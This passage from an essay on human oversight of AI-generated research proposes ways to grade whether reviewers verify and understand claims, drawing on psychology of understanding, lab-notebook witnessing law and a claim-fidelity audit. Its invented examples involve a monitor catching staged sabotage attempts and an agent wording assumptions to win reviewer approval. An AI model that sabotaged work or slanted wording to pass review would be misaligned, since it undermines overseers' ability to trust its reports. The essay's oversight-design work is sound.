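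Medvedev and colleagues explain that the method works less well for empirical claims. Lean derives conclusions from assumptions, but scientists mostly work in the opposite direction, from observations to a theory that would have predicted them. No amount of data formally proves such a theory. An agent can make the argument deductive by adding an assumption, typically a probability model, but the hard part is then justifying that assumption.

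Suppose a monitor flags 190 of 200 staged attempts at sabotage. Lean can confirm that the true detection rate is above 90%, with 95% confidence, provided that the staged attempts are independent and resemble those the model would really make. The resemblance is much more doubtful than the calculation, and it is the sort of fuzzy judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The agent also wrote the assumption of resemblance, perhaps in the wording that reviewers are most likely to approve.

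The proposal still saves effort because it directs reviewers to the lines that need their judgement. Reviewers will need to know their subject well. According to Medvedev and colleagues, they will also need to read Lean or a similar language fluently, which few chemists or alignment researchers can currently do.

### From a report to a ranked list

A lab could apply these arguments through the following monthly procedure, though nobody has yet tested it as a whole. The first step is to split each report into claims. A sentence contains more than one claim if a reviewer could find one part true and another part false. For example, this invented sentence from a release report contains at least five claims: "The monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, so the model is safe to deploy." The step from the evidence to the decision needs to be listed separately, because the combination can be wrong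 even when every piece of evidence is right, as with the ten papers.

Next, somebody draws an arrow from each claim to whatever it rests on, including datasets, metrics and assumptions that the report never lists as findings. An agent can draft this map, but a person has to question it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a lab which lets an agent select the key papers has to trust the agent's judgement about what is important. They also warn that papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them seem related, so comparing papers in pairs won't find every connection. It helps to pick one assumption, suppose it false, and follow the arrows to see which conclusions would fall with it. (How to combine the entries along such a chain is a separate problem.)

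The same exercise identifies the *load-bearing* claims, those whose failure would change a decision. If two separate arguments each justify a release, neither is load-bearing alone, because the lab would make the same decision if either one failed. An assumption that both rely on is load-bearing, even if it appears only in a footnote.

The lab then ranks the claims by how much damage an error would do, how hard it would be to correct later, and whether anyone or anything independent has checked the claim. In the table, 3 is the most worrying score, and the last column is the product of the three scores.

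| Invented claim | Consequence | Difficulty of later correction | Lack of an independent check | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attempts resemble those the model would really make | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Taken together, the evidence justifies release | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Staff act on an alarm within ten minutes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| The monitor flagged 190 of 200 staged attempts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
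| The lab tested the version it is about to ship | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| The monitor adds 2% to running costs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The 95% figure, which most readers would remember, ranks fairly low. It matters a great deal, but anyone with the log can recount the flagged attempts, so it needs to be verified more than understood. The claim about resemblance ranks first because an error in it might go unnoticed until a real attempt got past the monitor. The difference between a 12 and an 18 isn't worth arguing over, since the scores are rough judgements and multiplying them doesn't make them precise. The scores are still good enough to sort a long list into claims somebody should understand, claims somebody should verify, and claims the lab will accept for now.

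### A month's budget

How far down the list people can go depends on their hours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab's agents produce 400 claims a month and its reviewers have 400 hours, roughly the time of three people who do little else. Verifying a claim takes 1 hour, and verifying and understanding it takes 6. If *u* is the number of claims that somebody understands and *v* the number that somebody only verifies, then

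6*u* + *v* = 400.

The lab could verify all 400 claims and understand none, or understand 66 and leave almost everything else unread. A reasonable compromise is to understand the top 40, which takes 240 hours, and use the other 160 hours to verify the next 160. The lab then accepts the remaining 200, including any that only a machine has checked.

The 6-hour average is the least certain number here, because the time needed to understand a conclusion varies far more than the time needed to check it. If the average turns out to be 9 hours, the original plan needs 520 hours. A lab that can't find the extra 120 hours has to cut part of the plan.

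| Plan | Understood | Verified only | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours per understood claim | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 9 hours, still understanding 40 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| 9 hours, still accepting only 200 | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The lab can choose between the two 9-hour plans by looking at what each gives up. The first gives up all human checking of the claims ranked 81st to 200th, and the second gives up human understanding of those ranked 26th to 40th. If those fifteen include assumptions that many other claims depend on, the lab should make sure people understand them and leave the 120 unchecked. If they are mostly measurements that a colleague could repeat, verifying them is probably enough. Either way, the record has to list the claims that moved to a lower level, or a manager who saw last month's figures will assume that people still check and understand the same claims.

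A lab could also try to reduce the work needed to understand its research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative pieces of work. A separate agent then reads only those and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions determines the condensed version's score. Reviewers would have far less to read. But the score measures what another AI can work out from the condensed version, so the lab would still have to test whether a person can do the same.

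## Grading understanding and testing the grade

To test whether somebody understands a claim, a lab first needs a definition of understanding that a person could fail to meet. Many philosophers of science connect understanding with explanation. Someone who understands why something happened knows what it depended on, and so can say what would have happened if things had been different. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, concludes that understanding is an ability rather than a feeling or a moment of insight, and that people judge each other's understanding by what they can do.

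Ylikoski describes three ways a person can show that they understand something. They can control it, for instance by repairing it. They can predict how it will behave, including in circumstances that never arise. Or they can explain it by stating the principles behind it. A good mechanic may manage the first two without being able to put the knowledge into words, but science also requires the third. Understanding also comes in degrees, and a person can understand some aspects of a thing and not others. One person may understand a computer's hardware and another its software, so a colleague learns very little from "she understands the computer". A reviewer may know exactly how a lab counted a monitor's detections but not why the monitor detects anything.

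People also have a *sense* of understanding, the feeling that they have understood something. The psychologist Frank Keil suggests that this feeling is our cue to stop looking for more information, which is useful because nobody has time to understand everything fully. But a reviewer with a few hours per claim will stop too early if the feeling comes too early, and experiments suggest that it often does.

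### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known experiments are by Leonid Rozenblit and Keil, from 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes them, participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation and rated themselves again. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and received an expert's explanation, giving further ratings along the way.

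The ratings fell sharply after people tried to explain, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence doesn't account for it. Later studies found it in experts too.

Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, a statistical effect. People who happen to rate themselves too high the first time tend to give a more average rating the second time, whatever they do in between. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses this rival account. Regression to the mean does not easily explain why ratings for recipes and other procedures hardly moved.

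Another part of the illusion comes from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, gave 83 students a list of devices. Some rated how well they understood each device in general, and others rated how deeply they understood its physical workings. All of them then had to explain a zipper and a manual air pump. The illusion was much smaller with the second wording, and for the pump it disappeared. The first group had apparently been rating how well they could use the devices. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the same confusion. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

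So asking a reviewer "Do you understand this result?" invites an inflated answer, and it is better to ask "Do you understand what makes the monitor flag an attempt?" Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had some students compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, expecting this to deepen their explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and the illusion of understanding grew. A reviewer who begins with "this is like the monitor we used last year" should perhaps be a little wary of feeling that they understand the new one.

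Wilson's own experiments are more encouraging. After people had explained some devices, they also lowered their ratings for devices they hadn't explained, and part of the correction remained a week later. A lab could easily use this by having reviewers explain one result from memory before they start on the month's list.

Ylikoski argues that, despite their training, scientists are in some ways worse off than the participants in these experiments. Scientists often have no expert explanation to compare theirs with, and much of what they rely on comes from fields they can't judge. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods, but none for presenting explanations.

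### Confidence and comprehension when an AI explains

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) applies this work to scientists who use AI. People easily mistake other people's knowledge for their own. In experiments, participants who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about it. Searching the internet has a similar effect, and students who answer test questions with AI help overestimate what they know. A reviewer who can ask an agent anything about its paper at any time could make the same mistake.

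Messeri and Crockett distinguish three illusions. A scientist with the illusion of explanatory depth believes they understand something because their model predicts it with 97% accuracy. A scientist with the illusion of exploratory breadth believes they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. A scientist with the illusion of objectivity forgets that the tool carries the assumptions of its developers and training data.

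A test on a single claim can catch only the illusion of depth. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten faults that had benchmarks, and a reviewer could fully understand all ten winning methods without considering which faults had no benchmark. To catch that omission, the lab has to add the choice of questions to its list of claims.

Messeri and Crockett argued mostly from older psychology. Several groups have since measured how AI explanations affect people's confidence and comprehension. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a similar one, whether or not that answer would be correct. For example, participants might see its answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. In a second phase, they also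 saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. The explanations helped, and what people wrote about their predictions suggests that some used them sensibly, but a gain of two percentage points doesn't justify a rise in confidence of more than a full point. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice. Explanations helped AI judges far more than people, by about 15 points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. The comparison is loose, because people saw only part of the material. Still, a lab that scores summaries by how much another AI can predict from them, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, could give a high score to a summary that barely helps human readers.

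*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four versions of an AI assistant with 85 participants at European universities, who had to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Users of the ordinary chatbot learned the least, though they felt they understood a lot. Users who got guided hints learned the most. A version built around "future-self explanations" took more effort, but brought people's sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding. Each version had about 21 users, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study, and the participants were students rather than professional reviewers.

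Other studies measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written text to charts of a model's behaviour raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, which in turn raised perceived trust. Readers may have understood more. But if a lab's record asked people to rate their own understanding, an agent could raise the ratings just by writing more pleasant prose. It could do so even for false claims, since earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations make people rely more on an AI's answers whether the answers are right or wrong.

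### A scale with two fields

A grade should therefore depend on what a reviewer did, and it needs separate fields for verification and understanding, because either can be high while the other is zero. cargo-crev, a tool for reviewing software packages, already has a separate field for understanding. The scale below is an untested proposal, and its cut-offs are guesses.

| Level | Verification: what the reviewer did | Understanding: what the reviewer showed |
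|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people merely accept the claim | Took no test, however carefully they read |
| 1 | Compared the claim with its artefact: the right run, metric or formal statement | Explained the claim and its assumptions without notes, to someone free to interrupt |
| 2 | Also repeated the deciding step, on cases of their own choosing | Also predicted the results of at least four changes, including one that should break the claim, and accounted for every miss |
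| 3 | Also tested the claim by a different route, after writing down what would count as failure | Also named the weakest step and modified the experiment unaided |

A claim counts as *verified* from V1 upwards, since a mismatch between claim and artefact would already show that something is wrong. It counts as *understood* only from U2, because the definition requires prediction as well as explanation. Machine checks belong in a third field, so that a Lean certificate never raises V. The volunteers who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 would get V2 and U0, an accurate and respectable grade. The entry should also name the part of the claim that the grade covers, just as "she understands the computer" is incomplete without specifying what she understands about it.

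Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a scheme that resembles this one but divides the matter differently. For each claim *g* it records four things. O(g) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the work an AI did. V(g) is 1 if people have completed the required verification and 0 if not. P(g) is 1 if the researchers present the claim as warranted, and R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for it. The central rule is

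P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅.

Under this rule, nobody may present a claim as warranted until people have verified it and at least one of them answers for it. O(g) doesn't appear in the rule, so the same standard applies to a claim that an AI produced alone and one that a person worked out by hand. This is sensible, and the proposed scale does the same. Stoyanov and Ilieva also note that V(g) = 1 means that verification is complete, not that the claim is true, since verification may show that the evidence is too weak.

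The scheme includes understanding under R(g). Anyone who takes responsibility accepts an obligation to understand the essential chain of evidence and to explain or defend it when challenged. But nothing records whether they have met that obligation. Someone who followed every step and someone who skimmed and signed in good faith are both members of R(g), and the difference shows only if somebody challenges them. Stoyanov and Ilieva list things that later versions might measure, including the quality of verification and the clarity of responsibility, but not understanding. A lab could keep their rule and add U as a fifth variable, requiring U ≥ 2 from at least one member of R(g) for load-bearing claims and accepting any level for the rest.

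Their advice on how to read an AI's argument is useful at every level. The AI records its main steps as it works, instead of constructing a tidy derivation afterwards. The researcher goes through them in the original order as if deriving the result personally, and asks for more detail wherever a step isn't clear. This is good preparation for the tests but can't replace them, because a reader who follows each step with the text open may still be unable to say what the steps depend on.

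### The tests one at a time

**Explaining without notes.** The reviewer explains the claim to a colleague, who interrupts. Half an hour is usually enough, so the exercise takes one person-hour. The main evidence for this method comes from the experiments on explanatory depth, which show that explaining lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. They don't show that a good explainer will spot errors. Wilson notes that even copying out somebody else's explanation lowers the ratings a little.

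Medicine has long used a version called teach-back, in which a patient repeats the doctor's instructions in their own words and the doctor explains again whatever the patient got wrong. Doctors tend to skip it. In 2003, Dean Schillinger and colleagues analysed recordings of diabetes appointments and found that doctors checked patients' recall or understanding of only 15 of 124 new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check had better blood sugar control, but the study was small and observational, so better doctors or easier patients could explain the link. Doctors using teach-back also know the right answer, an advantage that research labs often lack.

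Questions that interrupt a spoken explanation test understanding better than the explanation itself. A reader who had learned the wrong factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues describe could recite it fluently, but a colleague who asked "what happens at x = 0?" would quickly expose the error.

**Predicting a result before seeing it.** The reviewer chooses or receives an experiment that nobody has run yet and writes down what will happen, with a probability and a reason. Somebody then runs the experiment. Four predictions take about an hour of human time. The experiment may need little computing, as in Fujimura's wetlands study, where one command regenerates everything, or it may need a whole training run. The exercise is a small-scale version of preregistration, in which scientists publish their predictions before collecting data. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*,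 recommends preregistration to expose false beliefs about what one understands.

It is much harder to bluff through a prediction test than an explanation. But people can predict well for poor reasons. For example, someone who has noticed that small changes to this lab's monitors rarely matter can score well by always predicting "no difference".

**Saying which change would break the result.** Isaac Newton would have failed this test at least once. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) describe how somebody asked him in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton calculated correctly that the first is the most likely (67%, against 62% and 60%). He explained, roughly, that a player with twelve dice may throw a six and still lose, because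 they need a second one.

The explanation, though it sounds convincing, would apply equally to coins, for which the answer is reversed. Six coins show at least one head 98.4% of the time, and twelve show at least two heads 99.7% of the time. So the result depends on how likely each die is to show a six, which the explanation leaves out. Newton would have had to find that out if he had been asked what change would reverse the answer.

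The test takes perhaps fifteen minutes as part of the predictions, plus one run. Reviewers can cheat by naming something trivial, such as deleting the data, so the change should remove what this explanation depends on and keep what a rival explanation depends on. The test checks the claim as well as the reviewer. Anyone who believed the first abstract of the wetlands study would have predicted that shuffling the embeddings would destroy the improvement. It didn't, so their prediction would have been wrong because the abstract was wrong. Before marking a reviewer down for a wrong prediction, the lab should find out whether the reviewer or the claim was at fault.

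**Finding the weakest step.** The reviewer names the step most likely to be wrong and says how they would spend ten more hours checking it. This takes up to an hour and needs no computing. It is probably the best way to practise catching the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as an assumption shared by ten papers, but little direct evidence supports it as a test, and there is usually no answer key. A reviewer can also give a stock reply, such as "the sample is small", that fits almost any paper. Two reviewers can answer separately and compare, and a lab that plants errors has at least some cases with a known answer.

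**Modifying the experiment unaided.** The reviewer changes the code, data or proof so that it does something new, without an AI's help, and predicts the result beforehand. This comes closest to Ylikoski's idea of control. Will Sawin passed a severe version by sharpening OpenAI's unit-distance result. This test also takes by far the most time. At five hours each, testing the 40 claims that the lab in the earlier budget wants people to understand would take 200 hours, half of its reviewers' total time. The explanation and predictions take about two hours, which fits within the six hours budgeted per claim, alongside one hour for verification and three for reading. U3 therefore makes sense only for the few claims at the top of the list.

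A person may also fail only because their programming is rusty. People can sometimes get a modification to work by trial and error, which is why the test includes the prediction beforehand.

Some programmers have tried a quicker approach. Before they merge a change into the shared code, a tool reads the change, generates a few multiple-choice questions and blocks the merge until the author passes. The practice is new and has little track record. It takes a couple of minutes and will catch people who haven't looked at the code at all, so it may be worth the annoyance. But if the quiz has four questions with four options each and requires three correct answers, someone who can rule out two options per question and guesses between the rest will pass 31% of the time. Passing is a reasonable condition for starting a review, but it isn't enough to earn a level on the scale.

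### Four predictions, scored

In this invented example, a reviewer wants a grade of U2 for understanding the claim that a monitor flagged 190 of 200 staged sabotage attempts because it can read the agent's written reasoning. The reviewer has explained the claim well and now makes four predictions.

| Prediction | Probability given | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the written reasoning, the monitor flags fewer than 180 | 0.8 | It flagged 151 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
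| If a different model writes the attempts, it still flags more than 180 | 0.7 | It flagged 164 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Doubling the length of the logs changes fewer than ten verdicts | 0.9 | It changed three | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Most of the ten missed attempts were spread over several files | 0.6 | Seven were | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for a prediction that came true and 0 for one that didn't:

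(0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.175.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. A reviewer gets the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe.

So the reviewer beat the person who always answers 0.5, but four predictions are too few to show that this was more than luck. If the outcomes had been four coin tosses, the same probabilities would have scored 0.175 or better in 3 of the 16 possible cases, or 19% of the time. A single outcome can also change the score a lot: if the second prediction had come true, the score would have been 0.075 instead of 0.175.

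A perfectly calibrated reviewer would average exactly 0.175 with these four probabilities. Such a reviewer's score on four predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is more than the gap of 0.075 between 0.175 and 0.25. To make that gap twice the standard error, the lab would need about 28 such predictions, and they would have to be independent, because four predictions that all depend on the same assumption give little more information than one.

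The 0.25 is also easy to beat. If three in four such predictions come true, someone who knows only that and always answers 0.75 would have scored 0.1875 here, almost as good as the reviewer's score.

A reviewer who takes on 13 of the 40 claims each month makes about 52 predictions, so within a month or so the lab can learn whether that reviewer forecasts well in general. The lab will never have enough predictions to grade their understanding of one claim by the score alone, and the reasons they give are more informative for that. In this example, the first prediction came true for the reason the reviewer gave, which is decent evidence that they know what the monitor relies on. The second prediction failed, and the lab should care about it most because it bears on whether the staged attempts resemble real ones. The reviewer stays at U1 until they can explain the drop to 164 and have tested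 the new explanation with a fresh prediction. The entry should include the failed prediction whatever they find.

### When an AI prepares the answers

Any reviewer can ask a model for a clear explanation, a few shrewd predictions and a plausible weak step, then memorize them. Current models would provide good answers, so the lab's record of U2s would measure how well its models coach reviewers.

A person coached by an AI understands a claim if they can afterwards explain it, answer unexpected questions about it and predict new results alone. The kind of coaching probably matters, since guided hints did much better than ready answers in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues. A lab could let reviewers prepare however they like and take the AI away only for the test.

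That works for explanations and weak steps, provided that a person asks the questions and chooses some of them on the spot. It works less well for predictions that the reviewer writes at their desk, because a model may forecast experiments better than the reviewer does, and nobody would know if the reviewer had used one. The reviewer therefore has to make predictions in the room too, about changes that the questioner picks. This takes about another hour of a second person's time for each claim. At 40 claims a month, that is a tenth of the reviewers' hours. A lab that won't spend the time should write "unsupervised" next to the grade.

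Reviewers should not lose all their aids, though, because scientists think with diagrams, tables and instruments, and Ylikoski warns against locating all their understanding inside their heads. In every test except the first, a reviewer should be able to see the code and the data and write on paper. In all the tests, the reviewer should have no access to the agent's own explanation or to any model that could supply a new one.

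Closed rooms don't prevent shared errors. If the agent that did the research also coaches the reviewer, a mistake in its reasoning will turn up in the reviewer's explanation, where it looks like a second opinion. The reviewer should at least prepare with a different model, and preferably also with the raw data, though both models may have learned the same mistake.

A more radical objection is that testing reviewers without AI is pointless because they will always have it at work, so a lab should test the two together. This is fair for many claims. A manager who asks about running costs doesn't care whether the person answering remembered the figure or got it from a model. But the objection is weak for claims about whether an AI system is safe, because the model that helps with the answer may be the one under review or closely related to it. Somebody then needs to be able to notice that the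 answer is wrong without asking the model.

Whether the test works also depends on what happens to people who score low. If a U0 counts against reviewers in a performance review, they will find a way around any test, with or without AI. A lab that plans for 40 understood claims out of 400 expects most entries to be graded U0, and it should tell its reviewers so.

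## Writing the entry and having it witnessed

An entry in an understanding record has to persuade someone who wasn't there that a named person did a particular check on a particular day. Scientists have long used laboratory notebooks for much the same purpose, and patent law shaped how scientists in the United States kept theirs.

### The notebook and its second signature

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2024) describes the notebook as a complete record of procedures, data, calculations and thoughts for other researchers to use. It is also a legal document that helps prove patents and answer accusations of fraud.

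The legal use explains the fussier rules. Oregon State University's *Proper Maintenance of a Laboratory Notebook* reproduces a set that the law firm Darby & Darby wrote in 1997. Under these rules, one person writes in a bound book with numbered pages, in permanent black ink, if possible on the day of the work. They cross out mistakes instead of erasing them, and strike out any empty space at the bottom of a page. Once they have signed and dated a page, they may not change it and must put corrections in a new entry. The lawyers did not trust computer files because anyone can alter a file and its date, whereas an expert can test the age of ink and paper.

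A second person then signs the page as a witness. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, tells its scientists to have each page signed and dated as "read and understood" by someone who knows the field but isn't an inventor. *Process for witnessing of records*, from EQIPD, a European network for quality in preclinical research, adds that the witness should have taken no part in designing or running the experiment, but should preferably have watched some of it. The witness has to initial and date any change the author makes later.

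Guides disagree about how soon an entry should be witnessed. Darby & Darby wanted a witness every day, or at least every week, while EQIPD allows 14 days or a month. But in a 1986 case summarised in *Objective Tests (RCTA)*, on Bill Goodwine's Wiki, a court still accepted notebooks as evidence although colleagues had witnessed them months or about a year late.

Witnessing mattered because US patents on applications filed before March 2013 went to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. The later applicant needed evidence of an earlier invention date, and a witnessed notebook was often the best available. Patents now go to the first inventor to file. In *Record-Keeping and Proving Inventorship*, Burgy, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) point out that good records still help to settle who invented something, and that disputes under the old law will continue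 until at least 2034.

EQIPD warns that witnessing does not replace a quality-control review, in which someone confirms that the reported results are accurate and follow from the raw data. The two are easy to confuse because a page with two signatures looks as if someone has checked it.

### What the courts took the signature to prove

The clearest ruling on the words "read and understood" is *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), from the Federal Circuit, the US court that hears patent appeals. Pui Wong of Shell applied to patent a polymer in December 1985, and Stephen Hahn of Dow Chemical applied to patent the same polymer in June 1986. Hahn therefore had to show that he had made it before Wong applied. He submitted pages from his notebooks, with graphs of his measurements, and sworn statements from two colleagues, David Hughes and William Harris. Each stated that he had read and understood certain pages,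 and Hughes had signed two of the pages.

The court held that these statements corroborated only that the pages existed on a certain date, not what was written on them. Neither colleague stated that Hahn had carried out the experiments, explained what the graphs meant, or confirmed that the graphs were genuine.

The patent office's Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences had been stricter. In *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989), it found that the statements didn't even show that the two men had read the pages before Wong applied. The signed pages had a stamp dated October 1984, but the board would not rely on it because no sworn statement explained it. When Hahn then offered more evidence, the board refused to consider it because his lawyers' only excuse for the delay was that they had not fully appreciated the rule.

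Hughes and Harris could confirm only what came from Hahn's own notebook, so their statements added no independent evidence. Neither decision accuses them of lying. A reviewer who reads only an agent's paper, however carefully, is in the same position. On this point the board quoted a 1959 decision, according to which scientists accept each other's reports on faith until somebody disproves them, but the law does not. A researcher would therefore do better, according to that decision, to share a laboratory with a colleague.

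In *Medichem v. Rolabo* (2006), also a Federal Circuit case, two drug makers in Barcelona had patented a way of making loratadine, the active ingredient of the allergy drug Claritin. Medichem needed to prove that it had used the process before February 1997. It had plenty of documents but little independent support for them.

- Its dated measurements showed, at most, that its chemists had possessed loratadine by then. They did not show which process had produced it.
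- The inventors' own notebooks had no witness, so the court gave them minimal weight.
- A colleague who was not an inventor, Lola Casas, had also kept a notebook. But Casas had not signed it and did not testify, and one of the inventors said that she and Casas sometimes wrote in each other's notebooks.

Medichem had also admitted to backdating other documents. The trial judge had still found in its favour, and the Federal Circuit reversed that decision.

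Under the court's standard, judges weigh all the evidence together. Nobody needs to have watched the inventor work, but some of the evidence has to come from a source other than the inventors, so one co-inventor can't corroborate another. A lab should be similarly wary of letting one agent corroborate another built on the same model. The loratadine measurements also closely resemble the misattributed figures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers, which were genuine but came from a different run.

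An eyewitness may not have seen enough to support a claim. Filewrapper's *Corroboration of reduction to practice must corroborate that invention worked* (2007) describes a case in which a witness had seen the device in the laboratory, but the claim to an earlier date failed because no independent evidence showed that the device worked.

A signature with no description of how the signer checked the work is very weak evidence of verification. It shows that a document existed and, if the signer is honest, that somebody read it. "I re-ran the monitor on 25 logs that I picked and compared the totals" is much better, because a stranger can look for those 25 runs in the software's own logs and ask the signer about them.

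Patent courts worried mainly about fraud. Most reviewers in a research lab will be honest, and are more likely to show the sincere overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil measured. Independent evidence helps with both problems, because a witness who asks questions may discover that a reviewer is bluffing or mistaken.

It is also easier to prove to a court that someone had an idea than that they carried it out. The Federal Circuit noted in the Medichem case that a notebook can do more to corroborate the idea than the work, since the idea is there on the page. Similarly, if a witness saw a reviewer's written predictions before the experiment ran, the page is good evidence of what the reviewer expected, but no evidence that the reviewer also recounted the results.

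### A signature with a stated meaning

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required signed electronic records that it regulates to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (21 CFR 11.50). The rule's current text, *Signature manifestations* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires these details to appear whether the record is read on a screen or on paper.

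When the FDA (1997) issued the rule, one critic objected that it would not prevent inaccurate entries. The agency replied that the rule's purpose was instead to document who signed, when, and what they meant by signing. A user code can't replace the printed name, partly because the agency wanted signers to feel the importance of signing. Someone who signs for another person has to use their own name and note that they are signing on that person's behalf. The agency also wanted a technical link between signature and record, so that nobody could easily copy a signature onto a different record. Cryptographic signing now provides that link well.

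Other critics feared that they would have to write long explanations. The FDA reassured them that the statement need only show what the signer meant by signing, so the single word "review" is enough. That word distinguishes a reviewer from an author, which a bare name would not, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer spent five minutes skimming or a week re-running experiments.

Electronic notebooks follow the paper procedure closely. In LabArchives, the notebook's owner can require a witness for each page, though the default is no signing. The author signs the page, which freezes it, and chooses a witness, who receives a notification and clicks "Witness" or "Reject". If the witness confirms, the software locks the page permanently and shows the time of both signatures. eLabJournal's *Witnessing Experiments* describes nearly the same steps. Amending a locked experiment requires adding a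 comment or making a linked copy, so the original is preserved, as it is when a chemist crosses out a line in ink.

Neither system asks a witness who agrees to write anything, though both let a witness who refuses explain why. In an understanding record, the agreements need explaining more, because people will later rely on them. LabArchives still accepts comments on a locked page, so a lab could fairly easily have the witness use one to describe what they did. Letting the author choose the witness is a bigger weakness, because a busy author will tend to pick whoever approves entries fastest.

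### Freezing the claim and logging the decisions

A precise description of a check is little use if the claim is later reworded. Eigner and colleagues, who separated the claim, the artefact and the verdict, built a framework for this problem. It combines checking tools with an audit, four decisions by a person, and a report on who contributed what.

First, the software freezes a list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. (Anthropic's frozen mini-papers do the same for an agent's description of its method.) The AI then writes a separate version of each claim for each tool, always from the frozen wording. If it translated one tool's code for the next tool, a single misreading could spread to all of them, and their agreement would not be evidence for the claim. The AI also turns every artefact back into a literal sentence, such as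 "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", which a person can compare with the claim.

The next step is the *fidelity audit*, which examines whether each check addressed the claim as its author stated it. The auditor may be an AI, but it sees only the frozen claims, the source text and the final artefacts, not the reasoning of the AI that built the artefacts. It independently works out which artefact checks which claim and compares its answer with the builder's. It also changes one assumption, constant or piece of data at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes after a change that ought to matter, it never used that item. A reviewer who names the change that would break a result is doing a similar exercise, but one that tests the reviewer rather than the check.

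Each claim gets one of five verdicts. *Faithful* means that the audit found no difference between the artefact and the claim. *Proof-changed* means that the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's. *Not proven* means that an honest attempt failed, and *undecided* means that nobody can establish whether the artefact matches the claim. *Statement-changed* means that the artefact answers a different question from the author's, and it is the worst verdict because a reader would mistake that answer for an answer to the author's question.

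A person decides at four points:

- **H1, before the run:** what the claims are, what would count as success, and how to read any wording that the software shouldn't settle by itself.
- **H2, after the tools have run:** whether the software read each claim as its author meant it. If it didn't, the person restates the claim and starts a new run, and the old one stays on file.
- **H3, after the audit:** what to do about each mismatch. The person can order another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, approve a new version of the claim, or stop and list the gaps.
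- **H4, at the end:** whether to accept the verdicts, and how to classify doubtful items in the final report.

That final report, the *dialog report*, reconstructs from the conversation which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. Its main part is a ledger of corrections, meaning messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for success. The ledger counts both the person's corrections of the AI and the AI's corrections of the person. Eigner and colleagues refuse to calculate an overall "AI share" because one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code have no common unit.

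The ledger could be useful evidence of understanding, since a reviewer whose objection made an agent redo its analysis had probably followed that analysis. An empty ledger is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may not have followed the analysis or may have understood everything and found nothing wrong.

Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of the framework on two claims on 21 October 2026. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Mathematicians disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, but it makes no difference here, so a default rule settled the question. The second was that the largest value of x·e^(−x) is 0.37, which the software split into an exact and a rounded reading. Lean and the Wolfram Language both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the right value but couldn't show that it was the maximum, so its results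 were inconclusive for both readings. The tools took about a minute and a half in total. The author then chooses between the two readings at H2.

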